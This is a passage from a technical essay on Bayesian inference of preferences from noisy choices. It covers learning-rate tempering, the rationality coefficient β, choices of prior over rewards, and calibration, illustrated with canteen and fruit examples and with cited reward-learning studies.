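The result is called a power posterior, and the broader approach is generalised Bayesian inference. η is usually called the learning rate, though it does not measure how fast the agent learns. *Semi-Modular Inference* (2020) says that η calibrates the influence of the prior relative to the data. At η = 1 the formula is ordinary Bayes, and at η = 0 the observer keeps the prior. Between these values, each choice counts as a fraction η of a choice, so ten choices at η = 0.5 count as much as five choices in the same proportions.

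For apples and pears the two adjustments are interchangeable. Each apple adds ηβ to the log odds, so β = 1 with η = 0.1 gives the same posterior as β = 0.1 with η = 1. This is a special case, which arises because the denominators cancel. In the canteen, with equal priors on the three original hypotheses, the results differ:

| Setting | d = 2 | d = 0.5 | d = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 1, η = 1 | 0.26 | 0.73 | 0.01 |
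| β = 0.3, η = 1 | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.12 |
| β = 1, η = 0.3 | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.15 |

Lowering β makes the customer look more erratic and fonder of salad, so d = 2 becomes the leading hypothesis. If η is lowered instead, d = 0.5 still fits best, but the observer is less sure of it. As η grows, the posterior concentrates on the best-fitting reward function, whatever the prior, unless the prior excludes that function. A very high β, however, can make the posterior depend mainly on the prior, as the next part shows.

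The case for using η is strongest when the likelihood is wrong. The daily smoker's seven cigarettes may all come from one craving. Setting η to 1/7 makes the week count as one evening and lowers the probability of a contented smoker from more than 99% to 23%. If the model were correct, probability theory would require η = 1. *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* (2020) summarises an argument by Bissiri and colleagues that a wrong model leaves η undetermined. When the model is wrong, the target of inference is the parameter that minimises an average loss. Doubling the loss doesn't change which parameter minimises it, so the loss alone can't determine how much weight the data should get relative to the prior.

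A low η can also throw away good evidence. *Exploring Learning Rate Selection in Generalised Bayesian Inference using Posterior Predictive Checks* (Zafar and Nicholls, 2024) fitted a model that sorts the uses of a word by sense, and got the best results at η = 0.6. At 0.3, the posterior was too diffuse and the fitted senses too similar to be useful. For agents with systematic biases, though, even η = 0, which leaves the prior unchanged, can be the better choice. In simulations, *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) found that treating such agents as noisily rational could give worse results than keeping the prior.

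The observer still has to choose η, and *Semi-Modular Inference* recommends an outside criterion, such as how well the model predicts new data. Zafar and Nicholls use a posterior predictive check, which simulates data from the fitted model and compares them with the real data. *When can a posterior predictive check identify the learning rate?* (2026) proves that in a standard Gaussian linear model this check can't distinguish between values of η at any sample size.

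A fixed η also delays the effect of a wrong model without removing it. If the smoker lights up on 70 evenings in a row, at η = 1/7 these count as ten independent choices, and the observer is again more than 99% sure that the person is content to smoke. *Bayesian inference for the learning rate in Generalised Bayesian inference* (2025) cites a general result that, as long as η stays bounded, the model's predictions approach those of the best-fitting parameters as the data accumulate. An observer who expects a lot of data would do better to correct the model of the agent's mistakes.

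### Agents who almost never err

With apples and pears, a very high β makes the observer certain after a single choice. This seems unwise with any real agent, and some models prevent it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a model by Christiano and colleagues (2017) in which a person follows the noisy-rationality rule 90% of the time and otherwise chooses at random. One choice between two options can then multiply the odds by at most 0.95/0.05 = 19, however high β is. An observer who started at 9 to 1 against the agent preferring apples would, after seeing it choose one apple, assign that preference a probability of at most 0.68.

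A high β has a less obvious effect when several hypotheses agree about which option is best. After a single choice, the posterior can be written as

P(R | choice) ∝ P(R) / (1 + Σ exp(β × (value of the other option − value of the chosen option)))

where the sum runs over the options the agent passed over. Ghosal and colleagues use this form to work out what happens as β goes to infinity. If some other option was better under R, the sum grows without limit and R drops out. If the chosen option was the only best one, the sum goes to zero and R keeps its prior weight. If k options tied for best, the formula divides the prior weight by k. So a choice only rules hypotheses out and, apart from ties, the survivors keep their prior ratios. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* this limit appears as a set of constraints on the reward function. The paper notes that most methods for recovering rewards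 from comparisons have used constraints instead of probabilities.

Suppose the canteen customer now orders salad ten times in a row, and the observer again starts with equal priors on d = 2, d = 0.5 and d = −1. The probability of d = −1 soon becomes negligible. At β = 1 the posterior probability of d = 2 is 0.97, because a customer with only a slight preference would probably have ordered about four burgers. At β = 5 it falls to 0.69, and at β = 10 to 0.52. In the limit of infinite β it is exactly 0.50, so the odds between a strong preference and a slight one stay at their prior value however many salads the customer orders.

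The example also qualifies a proposition by Ghosal and colleagues that an observer becomes more confident as β increases. Their proof covers only β = 0 and the limit as β goes to infinity, and in this example confidence peaks between the two.

The direction of a preference and its strength therefore call for different amounts of data. For a true difference of 1, the standard large-sample formula puts the standard error of the estimated difference after n choices at 1 / (β√(n p(1 − p))), where p is the chance of the better option. This gives:

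| β | Choices to overturn 9 to 1 on direction | Choices to estimate strength to within 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 440 | 40,000 |
| 1 | 5 | 510 |
| 5 | 1 | 600 |
| 10 | 1 | 22,000 |

The strength of a preference is easiest to estimate at about β = 2.4, when the agent errs on 8% of choices and 230 choices are enough. It is harder to estimate at low β, because the agent's choices hardly depend on what it values, and at high β, because the agent makes almost no errors for the observer to count.

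Chan and colleagues prove that in some problems with one situation and two actions, a perfectly rational agent's behaviour reveals nothing about its reward function, while a noisily rational agent's policy reveals it completely. For example, if apples are better under every hypothesis and the hypotheses differ only in how much better, a perfectly rational agent always takes the apple, but a noisily rational agent takes it with a different frequency under each hypothesis. The advantage also appeared in less contrived cases: on 20 small random problems, an observer who knew how the agent chose learned more from an agent with β = 10 than from a perfectly rational one.

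A perfect chooser can still reveal the strength of a preference if the options vary. If salad involves a wait that lowers its value to the customer by 0.7, a customer with d = 2 still orders it and one with d = 0.5 doesn't, so the observer can tell them apart from one such lunch. Each new trade-off gives an upper or lower bound on d, so the observer needs to see different choices rather than repeats of the same one.

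Agents that are still learning what they like raise a similar difficulty. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a film viewer who tries several genres before settling on thrillers. The viewer experiences the rewards, and an observer tries to estimate them from the choices alone. The paper first assumes only that the viewer is a no-regret learner, which means that the viewer's average shortfall, compared with always taking the best action, goes to zero as the number of choices grows.

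The observer can easily find out what a no-regret learner likes best by guessing, at every step, that the learner's last action is worth 1 and every other action is worth 0. Acting on these guesses loses at most 1 more in total than the learner does. But no method can guarantee anything about how the learner values the other actions. To prove this, Abdel Sadek and colleagues consider a learner that always takes the same action. It has no regret if that action is worth 1 and the others nothing, and it also has none if all the actions are equally good. The behaviour is identical in both cases, so any estimate must be badly wrong in at least one of them, however much data the observer has. A no-regret learner can break ties the same way every time, so it need not eventually try another action, as an agent that picks at random among equally good options would.

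The researchers get a better result for a learner that is noisily rational. Its estimates of the rewards converge on the true ones, but β stays fixed, so it never stops making errors. The observer measures how often the learner chooses each action, takes the logarithms of those frequencies and divides by β. For example, if β = 1 and the learner chooses apples 73% of the time and pears 27%, the observer infers that apples are worth ln(0.73/0.27), or about 1, more than pears. If the learner improves fast enough, the observer's average error goes to zero.

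The guarantee is weak when β is very small or very large, because part of the error bound is proportional to 1/(βκ), where κ is the probability of the rarest action. For two options that differ by 1, this factor is about 21 at β = 0.1, 3.7 at β = 1, 30 at β = 5 and 2,200 at β = 10.

When the options stay the same, the observer can learn how strong a preference is only from the agent's errors, and so needs the right model of those errors. Suppose an agent picks the worse of two options once in 1,000 choices. The options then differ by 6.9 under the exponential rule at β = 1, but by only 4.9 under the matching probit rule.

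Response times could show how strong a preference is without relying on errors. For example, a customer who always orders salad might reveal a strong preference by ordering it without hesitation. *Time will tell* (2018) shows that an observer who knows how long people took to make each choice can often infer which option they prefer without assuming anything about the shape of the noise. The method has to compare whole distributions of response times, not just averages. *ResponseRank* (2025) uses response times to train reward models, on the grounds that they often track the difference in value between two options.

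### Conditions under which the prior dominates

When βd is below about 1, n choices between options that differ by d contribute about n(βd)²/2 to the log odds. If this is much smaller than the log of the prior odds, the prior will usually determine the answer. For example, 20 choices at β = 0.5 between options that differ by 0.5 contribute about 0.6, compared with the 2.2 needed to overturn odds of 9 to 1. The prior can therefore dominate when the choices are few, β is low or the options are nearly equal. Because βd is squared, halving either β or d has the same effect as discarding three quarters of the data.

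Repeating the same situation is a fourth condition, and the test doesn't detect it. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* illustrates this with a robot that can cross a rug or go round it. A person compares one route of each kind and prefers the one round the rug. If we assume the person makes no errors, this rules out every reward function that rewards crossing the rug. But both routes end at the goal, so the comparison gives no information about how much the person cares about reaching it. After a thousand such comparisons, the observer could be sure about the rug and still have only the prior to go on about the goal. A demonstration does provide evidence about the goal, because the person could have shown a route that missed it. Even varied situations can't distinguish between all reward functions, because some predict the same behaviour in every situation.

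The fifth condition is a prior probability of zero, which no number of choices can raise because zero times any likelihood is still zero. By contrast, an observer who gives "apples" one chance in a million needs about 30 choices at β = 1 to reach even odds.

A list of hypotheses gives zero probability to whatever it leaves out, usually unintentionally. A uniform prior over a bounded range, such as Ramachandran and Amir use, does the same to values outside the range. Suppose the canteen customer's true d is 2 but the observer's range stops at 0.5. As the lunches accumulate, the posterior concentrates more and more tightly just below 0.5. The prior's upper limit has fixed this answer, although a narrow posterior usually means that the data have outweighed the prior.

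## Choosing a prior over preferences

Stopping the canteen customer's range at 0.5 was a bad choice of prior, but removing the limit still leaves the observer with a prior to choose. Ramachandran and Amir suggest treating each state's reward as an independent draw from the same distribution, because this adds the least extra information. The observer then chooses the shape of that distribution, or replaces independence with something more specific. The main options are:

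| Prior | Belief it expresses |
|---|---|
| Uniform within bounds | Every reward in the range is equally likely |
| Gaussian around 0 | Most states matter little, and huge rewards almost never occur |
| Laplace around 0 | Most states hardly matter, and a few matter a lot |
| Beta with peaks at both ends | Most states are worth little, and a few are goals |
| Ising | Neighbouring states tend to have similar rewards |
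| Dirichlet | The states share out a fixed total of reward |

### Small rewards, goals and fixed totals

Gaussian and Laplace priors with the same standard deviation can give different answers. With a standard deviation of 1, the Laplace puts 13% of rewards within 0.1 of zero and 1.4% more than 3 away from zero, compared with 8% and 0.3% for the Gaussian. Suppose the canteen customer takes 6 salads and 4 burgers, and β = 1. The most probable d is 0.29 under the Gaussian prior but exactly 0 under the Laplace, because as d increases from zero, the log likelihood initially rises at a rate of 1 per unit of d, while the log of the Laplace prior falls at a rate of 1.4.

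Ng and Russell's original algorithm used such a penalty without describing it as a prior. It maximises the margin by which the agent's actions outperform the next-best ones, minus a penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute rewards. Ramachandran and Amir show that, when the agent's policy is optimal and fully known, the algorithm's answer is the posterior mode under a Laplace prior. Choi and Kim show that the corresponding prior is uniform for Ng and Russell's other version, which works from samples of behaviour.

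Ramachandran and Amir recommend a Beta prior for planning problems, where most states have low rewards and a few are goals. However, the formula they print is symmetric, so it puts as many states in the top tenth of the range as in the bottom tenth (20% each). An asymmetric Beta fits their description better. For example, a Beta with parameters 0.05 and 0.45 puts about 83% of states in the bottom tenth and 4% in the top tenth.

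The Dirichlet prior comes from *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning* (Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf, 2011). It requires the rewards to be non-negative and sum to 1, which is meant to separate them from β. This rules out doubling every reward and halving β, because the rewards would then sum to 2. But the separation is incomplete, because shrinking all the rewards towards their average keeps their sum fixed, and a higher β can offset the effect on behaviour. For example, a customer with β = 1.06 who values salad at 0.9 and burgers at 0.1 orders salad 70% of the time, and so does a customer with β = 4.24 who values them at 0.6 and 0.4. Setting the lowest reward to 0 as well would remove this ambiguity.

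### Rewards that depend on their neighbours

Independence between the rewards of different states is often implausible. Ramachandran and Amir's example is an adventure game in which an agent explores a dungeon, collecting treasure and avoiding guards and traps. A state records the agent's position and facts such as whether it has the key and whether a door is locked. Two states are neighbours if they differ in one such fact, and their rewards are often similar. For instance, once the agent has the treasure, it no longer matters whether the door is locked.

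To express this they borrow the Ising model, which physicists use for magnets whose neighbouring atoms tend to line up:

P(R) ∝ exp(−J × Σ R(s)R(s′) − H × Σ R(s))

The first sum runs over pairs of neighbouring states and the second over all states. J sets how strongly neighbours' rewards depend on each other, and H shifts all rewards up or down. With the signs as printed, J has to be negative to make neighbours likely to have matching rewards. For example, if two neighbouring states can each have a reward of +1 or −1 and H = 0, learning that one reward is +1 raises the probability that the other is +1 from 0.50 to 0.73 at J = −0.5, but lowers it to 0.27 at J = +0.5. For rewards that vary smoothly, a Gaussian process prior makes states with similar features likely to have similar rewards.

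Ramachandran and Amir generated adventure games by filling dungeons with objects from a database of common-sense knowledge, then inferred the rewards under uniform, Gaussian and Ising priors. The Ising prior gave significantly more accurate rewards than the other two. Because the games came from the database, this is better evidence than if Ramachandran and Amir had drawn the true rewards from the Ising prior itself. But they measured only the error in the rewards, and a more accurate reward function doesn't necessarily lead to much better decisions.

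In Choi and Kim's grid experiments, the correct Gaussian prior gave much more accurate weight estimates than a uniform prior, but it improved the policies less consistently. The policies were better in five of the six problems and slightly worse in the smallest.

### Why a flat prior isn't neutral

A prior that is flat over one description of the preferences is uneven over others. An observer who knows nothing, for whom a uniform prior seems the natural choice, therefore still has to choose which description to make it uniform over.

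Suppose the canteen adds a sandwich, and the customer judges meals by taste and healthiness, with a weight for each. The burger scores 1 for taste and 0 for health, the salad 0 and 1, and the sandwich 0.7 for both. The observer knows only that neither weight is negative. The sandwich is the customer's favourite if neither weight is more than 7/3 times the other, and the probability of that depends on what the observer makes flat:

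| Flat over | Probability that the sandwich is the favourite |
|---|---|
| Each weight, from 0 to 1 | 0.57 |
| Taste's share of the total weight | 0.40 |
| The logarithm of each weight, for weights from 0.01 to 1 | 0.33 |

All three observers could claim to have no opinion. Their priors aren't uniform over preference orderings either. Three meals can be ranked in six ways, and the two rankings that put the sandwich last have probability zero in every row, because the sandwich always scores higher than the worse of the other two meals.

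The same thing happens with a single number. *Prior Distributions for the Bradley-Terry Model of Paired Comparisons* (Whelan, 2017) examines priors for rating sports teams from their results, using a model equivalent to the noisy-rationality rule for two options. Let p be the probability of choosing salad. Dividing a density over βd by p(1 − p) converts it to a density over p, so a prior that is flat over βd is 25 times as dense at p = 0.99 as at p = 0.5. At β = 1, a seemingly cautious uniform prior on d from −10 to 10 gives a 54% probability that the customer picks the same dish at least 99 times in 100. A prior that is flat over p gives 2%.

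With 7 salads and 3 burgers, the choice of prior hardly matters. The expected probability of another salad is 0.70 with a flat prior on d and 0.67 with a flat prior on p. The Jeffreys prior, a standard compromise that doesn't depend on the parametrisation, gives 0.68. After ten salads and no burgers, the flat prior on p gives 0.92 and the Jeffreys prior 0.95, but an unlimited flat prior on d gives no answer. The likelihood never falls as d increases, so the posterior has infinite total weight and can't be normalised. Ramachandran and Amir suggest this unlimited prior for observers who don't want to set a bound, but it works only if the data rule out extreme rewards.

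In sequences of decisions, the layout of the environment also matters. Suppose a corridor has two doors, the left leading to a single room and the right to a hall with three rooms, and the agent will settle in whichever room it likes best. If the four rooms have independent uniform rewards from 0 to 1, and the agent is patient and makes no mistakes, it goes right with probability 3/4 because the best room is more often there. Seeing the agent go right lowers the expected reward of the left-hand room only from 0.5 to 0.4, whereas seeing it go left raises that expected reward to 0.8. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) analyses this kind of asymmetry, and notes that it disappears for an agent that cares only about the next state if the immediate rewards have the same distribution.

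Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, point out that the usual uniform prior favours some policies in this way, and propose priors that give every policy equal weight. These priors suit an observer who has no idea how the agent will act. But to make both doors equally likely, the observer must assume that the left-hand room tends to be nicer, purely because of the floor plan. If a builder moved a wall, the prior over the agent's tastes would have to change. An observer who does know something about the agent's tastes should probably use that knowledge and accept that some policies will be more likely than others.

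### Learning the prior from other agents

Other agents' behaviour can supply the prior. In a hierarchical model, each agent's reward function is drawn from a population distribution with unknown parameters. The observer puts a prior, called a hyperprior, on those parameters and updates it with the behaviour of all the observed agents. The updated population distribution serves as the prior over the next agent's reward function.

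Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf built such a model for sets of related tasks, each with its own reward function. They simulated noisily rational agents, gave the observer one 50-step demonstration per task, and compared the hierarchical model with their older one, which assumed all tasks shared one reward function. With 20 tasks, the hierarchical model found better policies, and its lead grew as they added tasks. The older model slowly got worse, because each new task gave it more behaviour that no single reward function could explain. The test favoured the hierarchical model, since the researchers had drawn the rewards from the same kind of hierarchy the model assumed.

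When there is only one reward function to infer, a hyperprior in effect fattens the prior's tails. It teaches the observer little about a population, because each reward weight is drawn only once. Choi and Kim (2014), in *Hierarchical Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, warn that a wrong prior does most harm when data are scarce, and give each weight its own unknown mean and spread. With the settings they used, a weight exceeds 3 in size with probability 0.17, compared with 0.003 under a standard Gaussian, so the observer needs less evidence to infer an unexpectedly strong preference. Their model found better policies than the ordinary Bayesian version, but it also learned β from the data, while the ordinary version kept β at 1. They credit both changes, and the experiments don't separate their effects.

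In *Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Ratner and colleagues (2018) learn a prior for reward functions that are neural networks, which have too many parameters for anyone to choose priors by hand. Their method learns a starting point for the network's parameters. From that point, it adjusts the network in a few steps to fit a few demonstrations of a training task, then checks how well the adjusted network explains other demonstrations of the same task. It moves the starting point to improve that fit, and repeats the process over many tasks. Because the network can't move far in a few steps, the starting point works roughly like the mean of a Gaussian prior. The match is exact in simple cases, such as a quadratic log likelihood, but loose for deep networks.

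They trained it on 1,004 tasks in simulated houses, such as finding a cup or taking a vase to the living room. On new tasks, with five demonstrations each, the success rates were:

| Starting point | New tasks, familiar houses | New tasks, new houses |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 65% | 77% |
| Trained to fit all tasks on average | 61% | 73% |
| Learned prior | 77% | 83% |

Training on the average of all the tasks was worse than using no earlier tasks. A reward function that compromises between finding cups and moving vases isn't necessarily close to either. The learned prior helped most when data were scarce. In a separate set of navigation tasks, a random starting point did as well as the learned prior once there were 20 demonstrations.

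### When pooling misleads

Pooling assumes that the new agent comes from the same population as the others. Xu and colleagues state this assumption, although their method also worked on objects that were not in its training data.

Suppose the canteen's regulars prefer salad by 1.5 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5. A new customer takes 3 salads and 7 burgers. At β = 1, those choices alone give an estimate of d = −0.85, but with a Gaussian prior matching the regulars, the most probable value is 0.62, so the observer concludes that someone who orders burgers 70% of the time prefers salad. After 100 lunches in the same proportions, the estimate is −0.49, which has the right sign.

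This inference is reasonable if the newcomer is like the regulars, but not if they have, say, an allergy to the dressing. The observer can allow for both cases by assuming a 5% chance that a customer is unlike the others, and drawing d for such a customer from a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. After the same ten lunches, the probability that this customer is unlike the others rises to about 54%, and the regulars' tastes count for much less. Pooling is most dangerous when the new agent has made few choices and the population looks uniform, because the learned prior is then narrow and hard to overrule. The observer also has to decide which population the agent belongs to, and the regulars' choices don't show this.

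### Simulating behaviour from the prior

Few people can say whether a standard deviation of 10 is a sensible belief about rewards, but most can recognise absurd behaviour. So the practical test of a prior is to simulate what it implies:

1. Draw a reward function from the prior, and a value of β from whatever range seems plausible.
2. Compute the action values and simulate the agent in the task.
3. Repeat this a few thousand times and look at something familiar, such as how often the agent repeats itself or reaches a goal.
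4. If the behaviour is absurd, change the prior and start again.

Statisticians call the result the prior predictive distribution, and Whelan uses it to compare priors. For ten canteen lunches at β = 1, it looks like this:

| Prior | Same dish all ten times | Five of each |
|---|---|---|
| d uniform from −10 to 10 | 72% | 2% |
| d Gaussian, standard deviation 10 | 78% | 2% |
| d Gaussian, standard deviation 1 | 6% | 13% |
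| Probability of salad uniform from 0 to 1 | 18% | 9% |

The two priors that seem vaguest make the strongest predictions. An observer who knows how people choose lunch would probably reject both and keep one of the others. But this depends on β. At β = 0.1, the first prior gives only a 1% chance of ten identical lunches. The observer should also judge the simulations by what they knew before seeing the choices under study, because adjusting the prior until it reproduces those choices would count them twice.

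In sequential tasks, the simulation can expose problems that are hard to see in the formula. If a taxi driver could stop anywhere and every stretch of road had an independent uniform reward, a perfect planner would drive to a high-reward street and stay there forever. When Choi and Kim modelled 1,861 taxi trips in San Francisco, they avoided this by giving every road segment a negative reward and the destination a reward of zero, so that any driver the model allowed would want to reach the destination.

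## Setting the rationality coefficient

The simulated lunches looked plausible or absurd depending on β, so an observer who has chosen a prior over preferences must also decide how reliable the agent is. The observer can't infer this from the agent's choices alone, because they determine only the product of β and the rewards (β × d in the canteen).

The ambiguity matters most when the observer compares people. Say one customer orders salad 70% of the time and another 95% of the time, so βd is 0.85 for the first and 2.94 for the second. If both have β = 1, the second prefers salad about three and a half times as strongly. If both have d = 1, their preferences are equally strong and the second just chooses more reliably. Someone deciding which customer should get the last salad would need to know which is true, but observing more lunches wouldn't tell them.

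### Fixing the scale of the rewards

One remedy is to normalise the rewards, which means fixing their overall size by assumption. Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025), in *Blind Inverse Game Theory*, work this out for two players with opposed interests, each of whom responds to the other's play according to the noisy-rationality rule. The payoffs are weighted sums of known features, and the observer has to find the weights θ. Taking logs of the rule gives a linear equation for any two moves a and b:

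(difference in features between a and b) × βθ = ln(P(a) / P(b))

The observer estimates each move's probability from how often it occurs, solves for βθ by least squares, and then finds β and θ individually by assuming that θ has length 1 (the squared weights sum to 1). If the solution is (3, 4), its length is 5, so β = 5 and the weights are 0.6 and 0.8. Virk and colleagues prove that this identifies both β and θ if the moves differ enough in their features to separate all the weights and the players don't choose uniformly at random. Uniform play fits both a player who can't choose well and a game in which the choice of move doesn't matter.

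Virk and colleagues tested the method on 10,000 simulated plays with a true temperature (1/β) of 2. The average error in the weights was 0.12. An existing method that needs the temperature as an input had an error of 0.14 with the right value, 0.50 with a temperature of 1 and 1.04 with a temperature of 4. Rescaling alone explains nearly all of the added error, since halving a vector of length 1 moves it by 0.5 and doubling it moves it by 1. So the wrong temperatures gave roughly the right relative weights but the wrong overall size. The comparison also favours the new method, which used the true length of θ as an input, and that is as informative as the temperature. When Virk and colleagues supplied a wrong length, the method still recovered the relative weights, but its estimate of the temperature was off by the same factor as the length.

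A wrong scale does more harm when there is a prior over the weights, because β then also controls how strongly the prior affects their estimates. An observer who normalises several people's rewards in the same way assumes that they all care equally strongly overall.

Another remedy is to use a payoff with a known value. Suppose the canteen sells the same sandwich at two counters, one of them a euro cheaper, and the customer picks the cheaper one 88% of the time. Then β is 2 per euro, and a customer with βd = 0.85 values a salad at 0.42 euros more than a burger. Economists calculate willingness to pay in much the same way. This only works if the customer is as careful about prices as about food. If they rarely look at the price, the estimate of β will be too low and the inferred preference for salad will be too strong.

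The observer can also measure β separately, by giving the agent a task whose rewards the observer already knows. This is calibration.

### Leaving β at 1

Many researchers do none of these things. Ghosal and colleagues note that earlier work mostly left β out of the formula, which sets it to 1, or used one fixed value for every kind of feedback. This is still common in work on training language models from people's preferences. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a review of that field, writes the standard model without a β. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) includes a noise scale and then sets it to 1 "for simplicity". (Direct preference optimisation, a popular training method, does have a parameter called β, but it controls how far the trained model may move from the original one.)

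With one person, one kind of choice and no prior, setting β to 1 is harmless because it only defines the unit of reward as the difference at which the person picks the better option 73% of the time. The setting becomes a claim about the person once something else depends on the scale, such as a prior in the same units, a second person or a second kind of feedback.

### Calibrating on known rewards

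Ghosal and colleagues measured how much a wrong β harms reward inference when the rewards have a fixed scale. Their simulated people taught a robot to move around a 10-by-10 grid of coloured tiles with a goal in the bottom-right corner. They demonstrated routes, compared two routes, or stopped the robot partway along a route. Each reward function gave a number to each of four colours, scaled so that the vector of four numbers had length 1. There were only 1,000 candidate reward functions, so the researchers could compute the posterior exactly.

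For calibration, each simulated person answered five queries about each of four random reward functions, which the observer also knew. The observer set β to the value that made these 20 responses most probable, then asked five queries about a reward function it did not know. The score was the regret from acting on the posterior mean, scaled so that 0 meant doing as well as possible and 1 meant doing no better than random behaviour.

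When people were very noisy, the calibrated observer did much better than one who assumed β = 1, and almost as well as one who knew the true β. A rough calibration therefore seems to be enough. With 20 independent comparisons, the standard large-sample formula gives an error in β of at least a third of its value, and the error is that small only if the person picks the better option in each pair about 92% of the time.

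The researchers also simulated three systematic biases. In each case the person followed the noisy-rationality rule with β = 1, but applied it to distorted values:

- Myopic people gave too little weight to later rewards.
- People with an extremal bias judged a route mainly by its most intense moment.
- Optimists overestimated the chance of good outcomes, and pessimists underestimated it.

Fitting β to demonstrations helped with myopia and extremal bias, even though the true β was 1. These biases made people's choices look less reliable, and a lower fitted β accounted for that. With moderate amounts of both biases, regret was 0.37 with β fixed at 1, 0.11 with the fitted β and 0.05 for an observer who knew the biases, each with a margin of about 0.1. Fitting β did not help with optimism.

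Ghosal and colleagues offer a partial explanation. The β that best described a myopic person was about the same for every reward function, so a value from the calibration task carried over to the new task. For an optimist, the best β varied with the reward function, and strong optimism also produced behaviour that no reward function could explain well under the noisy-rationality rule. For extremely myopic people, β was stable and the fit was good, but fitting β still did worse than knowing the bias, because nearly all the reward functions explained the behaviour equally well.

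Seven people aged 21 to 58 then did a similar task. Each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five assigned reward functions. The demonstrations were deliberately hard: the marker moved six steps a second and slid onwards if the participant didn't press a key. The comparisons had no time limit. The researchers fitted β on four reward functions and tested it on the fifth. Compared with β = 1, fitting improved what the observer learned from demonstrations (p = 0.02). It made no significant difference for comparisons (p = 0.34), which people answered almost perfectly. Fitting helped most clearly when the observer could choose which kind of feedback to request (p = 0.0001). The 35 trials came from only seven people, so these p-values may overstate the evidence.

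The benefit was largest there because β also affects which questions are worth asking. Comparisons already have an advantage over demonstrations when β is low, and that advantage grows if people are also better at comparing than at demonstrating. In one simulation, β was 0.1 for demonstrations and 10 for comparisons, and using the right β mattered a lot for choosing the queries. In another, the observer assumed β = 10 for people whose true values were 1 or less, and using the right β mattered more for interpreting the answers.

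The main weakness of calibration is that people have to adopt someone else's reward function. They may pursue points on a screen more or less carefully than they pursue their own aims. Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge that such calibration will be difficult in some settings.

### Why a low value is usually safer

If good calibration data aren't available, Ghosal and colleagues advise erring on the low side. They support this with three propositions:

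1. If the person never errs, the true reward function maximises the likelihood whatever β the observer assumes.
2. The observer becomes more confident as the assumed β rises.
3. If the person makes a mistake, the likelihood of the true reward function falls exponentially as the assumed β rises.

The third proposition gives the main reason for caution. If someone picks an option worth 1 less than the best one, the probability of that choice under the true reward function is at most exp(−β). This bound is 0.37 at β = 1, 0.007 at β = 5 and 0.00005 at β = 10. An observer who assumes a high β will therefore explain a slip by inferring a preference that the person doesn't have. By the second proposition, which isn't true in every case, the observer will usually be confident in that inference.

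The first proposition is false in general. If it were true, a low β would do no harm with perfect choosers. The proof shows that the chosen option has a higher reward than the other options under the true reward function. For maximum likelihood to select the true reward function, that function must make the observed choices more probable than other reward functions do. For example, a perfect chooser who slightly prefers salad, with d = 0.5, orders it every time, but for any β above 0 that behaviour is more probable under d = 2. However, a correct choice, unlike a mistake, can never count heavily against the true reward function, because the rule always gives the best of k options a probability of at least 1/k.

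The table shows how large the asymmetry is in the apples-and-pears example. An agent with β = 1 prefers apples and makes ten choices, and the observer starts at even odds. The penalty is −ln of the probability that the observer ends up giving to "apples", averaged over everything the agent might do, so lower is better.

| Assumed β | Average penalty | Chance of being over 99% sure of "pears" |
|---|---|---|
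| 0 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.33 | 0.26 | 0 |
| 1 (correct) | 0.15 | 0.07% |
| 3 | 0.26 | 2.8% |
| 10 | 0.74 | 2.8% |

On average, overestimating β by a factor of three does about as much harm as underestimating it by the same factor, but the worst cases differ. An observer who assumes too low a β never does worse on average than one who ignores the choices, whereas an observer who assumes too high a value, β = 10, does.

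A low β has drawbacks too. The observer learns slowly: at an assumed β of 0.1, overturning prior odds of 9 to 1 takes about 48 of this agent's choices instead of 5. Until then, the observer's conclusion depends mostly on the prior, so a low β is only as safe as the prior. When the strength of a preference is unknown, assuming a low β also leads the observer to overestimate it, as in the canteen example. A friend who relied on that estimate would make the customer wait far too long for a salad.

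A slightly low β was also safer than a slightly high one in the QVIRL test by Bajgar and colleagues. They chose four values of β that produced behaviour ranging from random to optimal, and trained the method on every pairing of the expert's β with an assumed β. They repeated this 30 times with 1, 7 and 15 demonstrations, and measured how far the learner's probability for the best action fell below the expert's. The test scored predicted actions rather than inferred rewards, so it doesn't show that a low β recovers the strength of preferences. The researchers leave inferring β together with the rewards to future work.

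### Averaging over β

An observer who is unsure about β can give it a prior too, and average over the possible values instead of fixing one. Suppose an agent values one fruit at 1 and the other at 0, and the observer starts with even odds on which is which. The agent then picks six apples and four pears. With β fixed at 3, the lead of two apples gives odds of e⁶, or about 400 to 1, and a probability of 0.998 that the agent prefers apples. But at β = 3 the agent should pick the wrong fruit only 5% of the time, and would make exactly four mistakes in fewer than one in 1,000 sets of ten choices, so the same choices make this model very implausible.

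Now let β be 0.2 or 3 with equal probability. The likelihoods of the ten choices are:

| | β = 0.2 | β = 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent prefers apples | 0.00113 | 0.000004 | 0.00057 |
| Agent prefers pears | 0.00076 | 0.00000001 | 0.00038 |

The probability of "apples" is 0.00057 / (0.00057 + 0.00038) = 0.60. The choices favour β = 0.2 by about 500 to 1, and an agent that unreliable reveals little about what it likes. The prior then matters much more:

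| Prior odds | β fixed at 3 | β averaged over 0.2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Even | 0.998 | 0.60 |
| 9 to 1 against apples | 0.98 | 0.14 |

With the sceptical prior, the observer who fixed β at 3 has completely changed their mind, while the one who averaged over β has barely moved from 0.10.

The observer has to average the likelihoods across the values of β, so that the choices can count against the values that don't fit them. Using the average β instead would mean setting it to 1.6, the average of 0.2 and 3, which with even prior odds gives "apples" a probability of 0.96.

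When β is known, only the lead matters, meaning the number of apples chosen minus the number of pears. Averaging over β makes the individual counts matter too. If β is equally likely to be 0.2 or 3, the probability that the agent prefers apples is 0.86 after it chooses two apples and no pears, but 0.60 after six apples and four pears. The second figure is lower because the four pears are evidence that the agent chooses less reliably, as well as evidence against a preference for apples.

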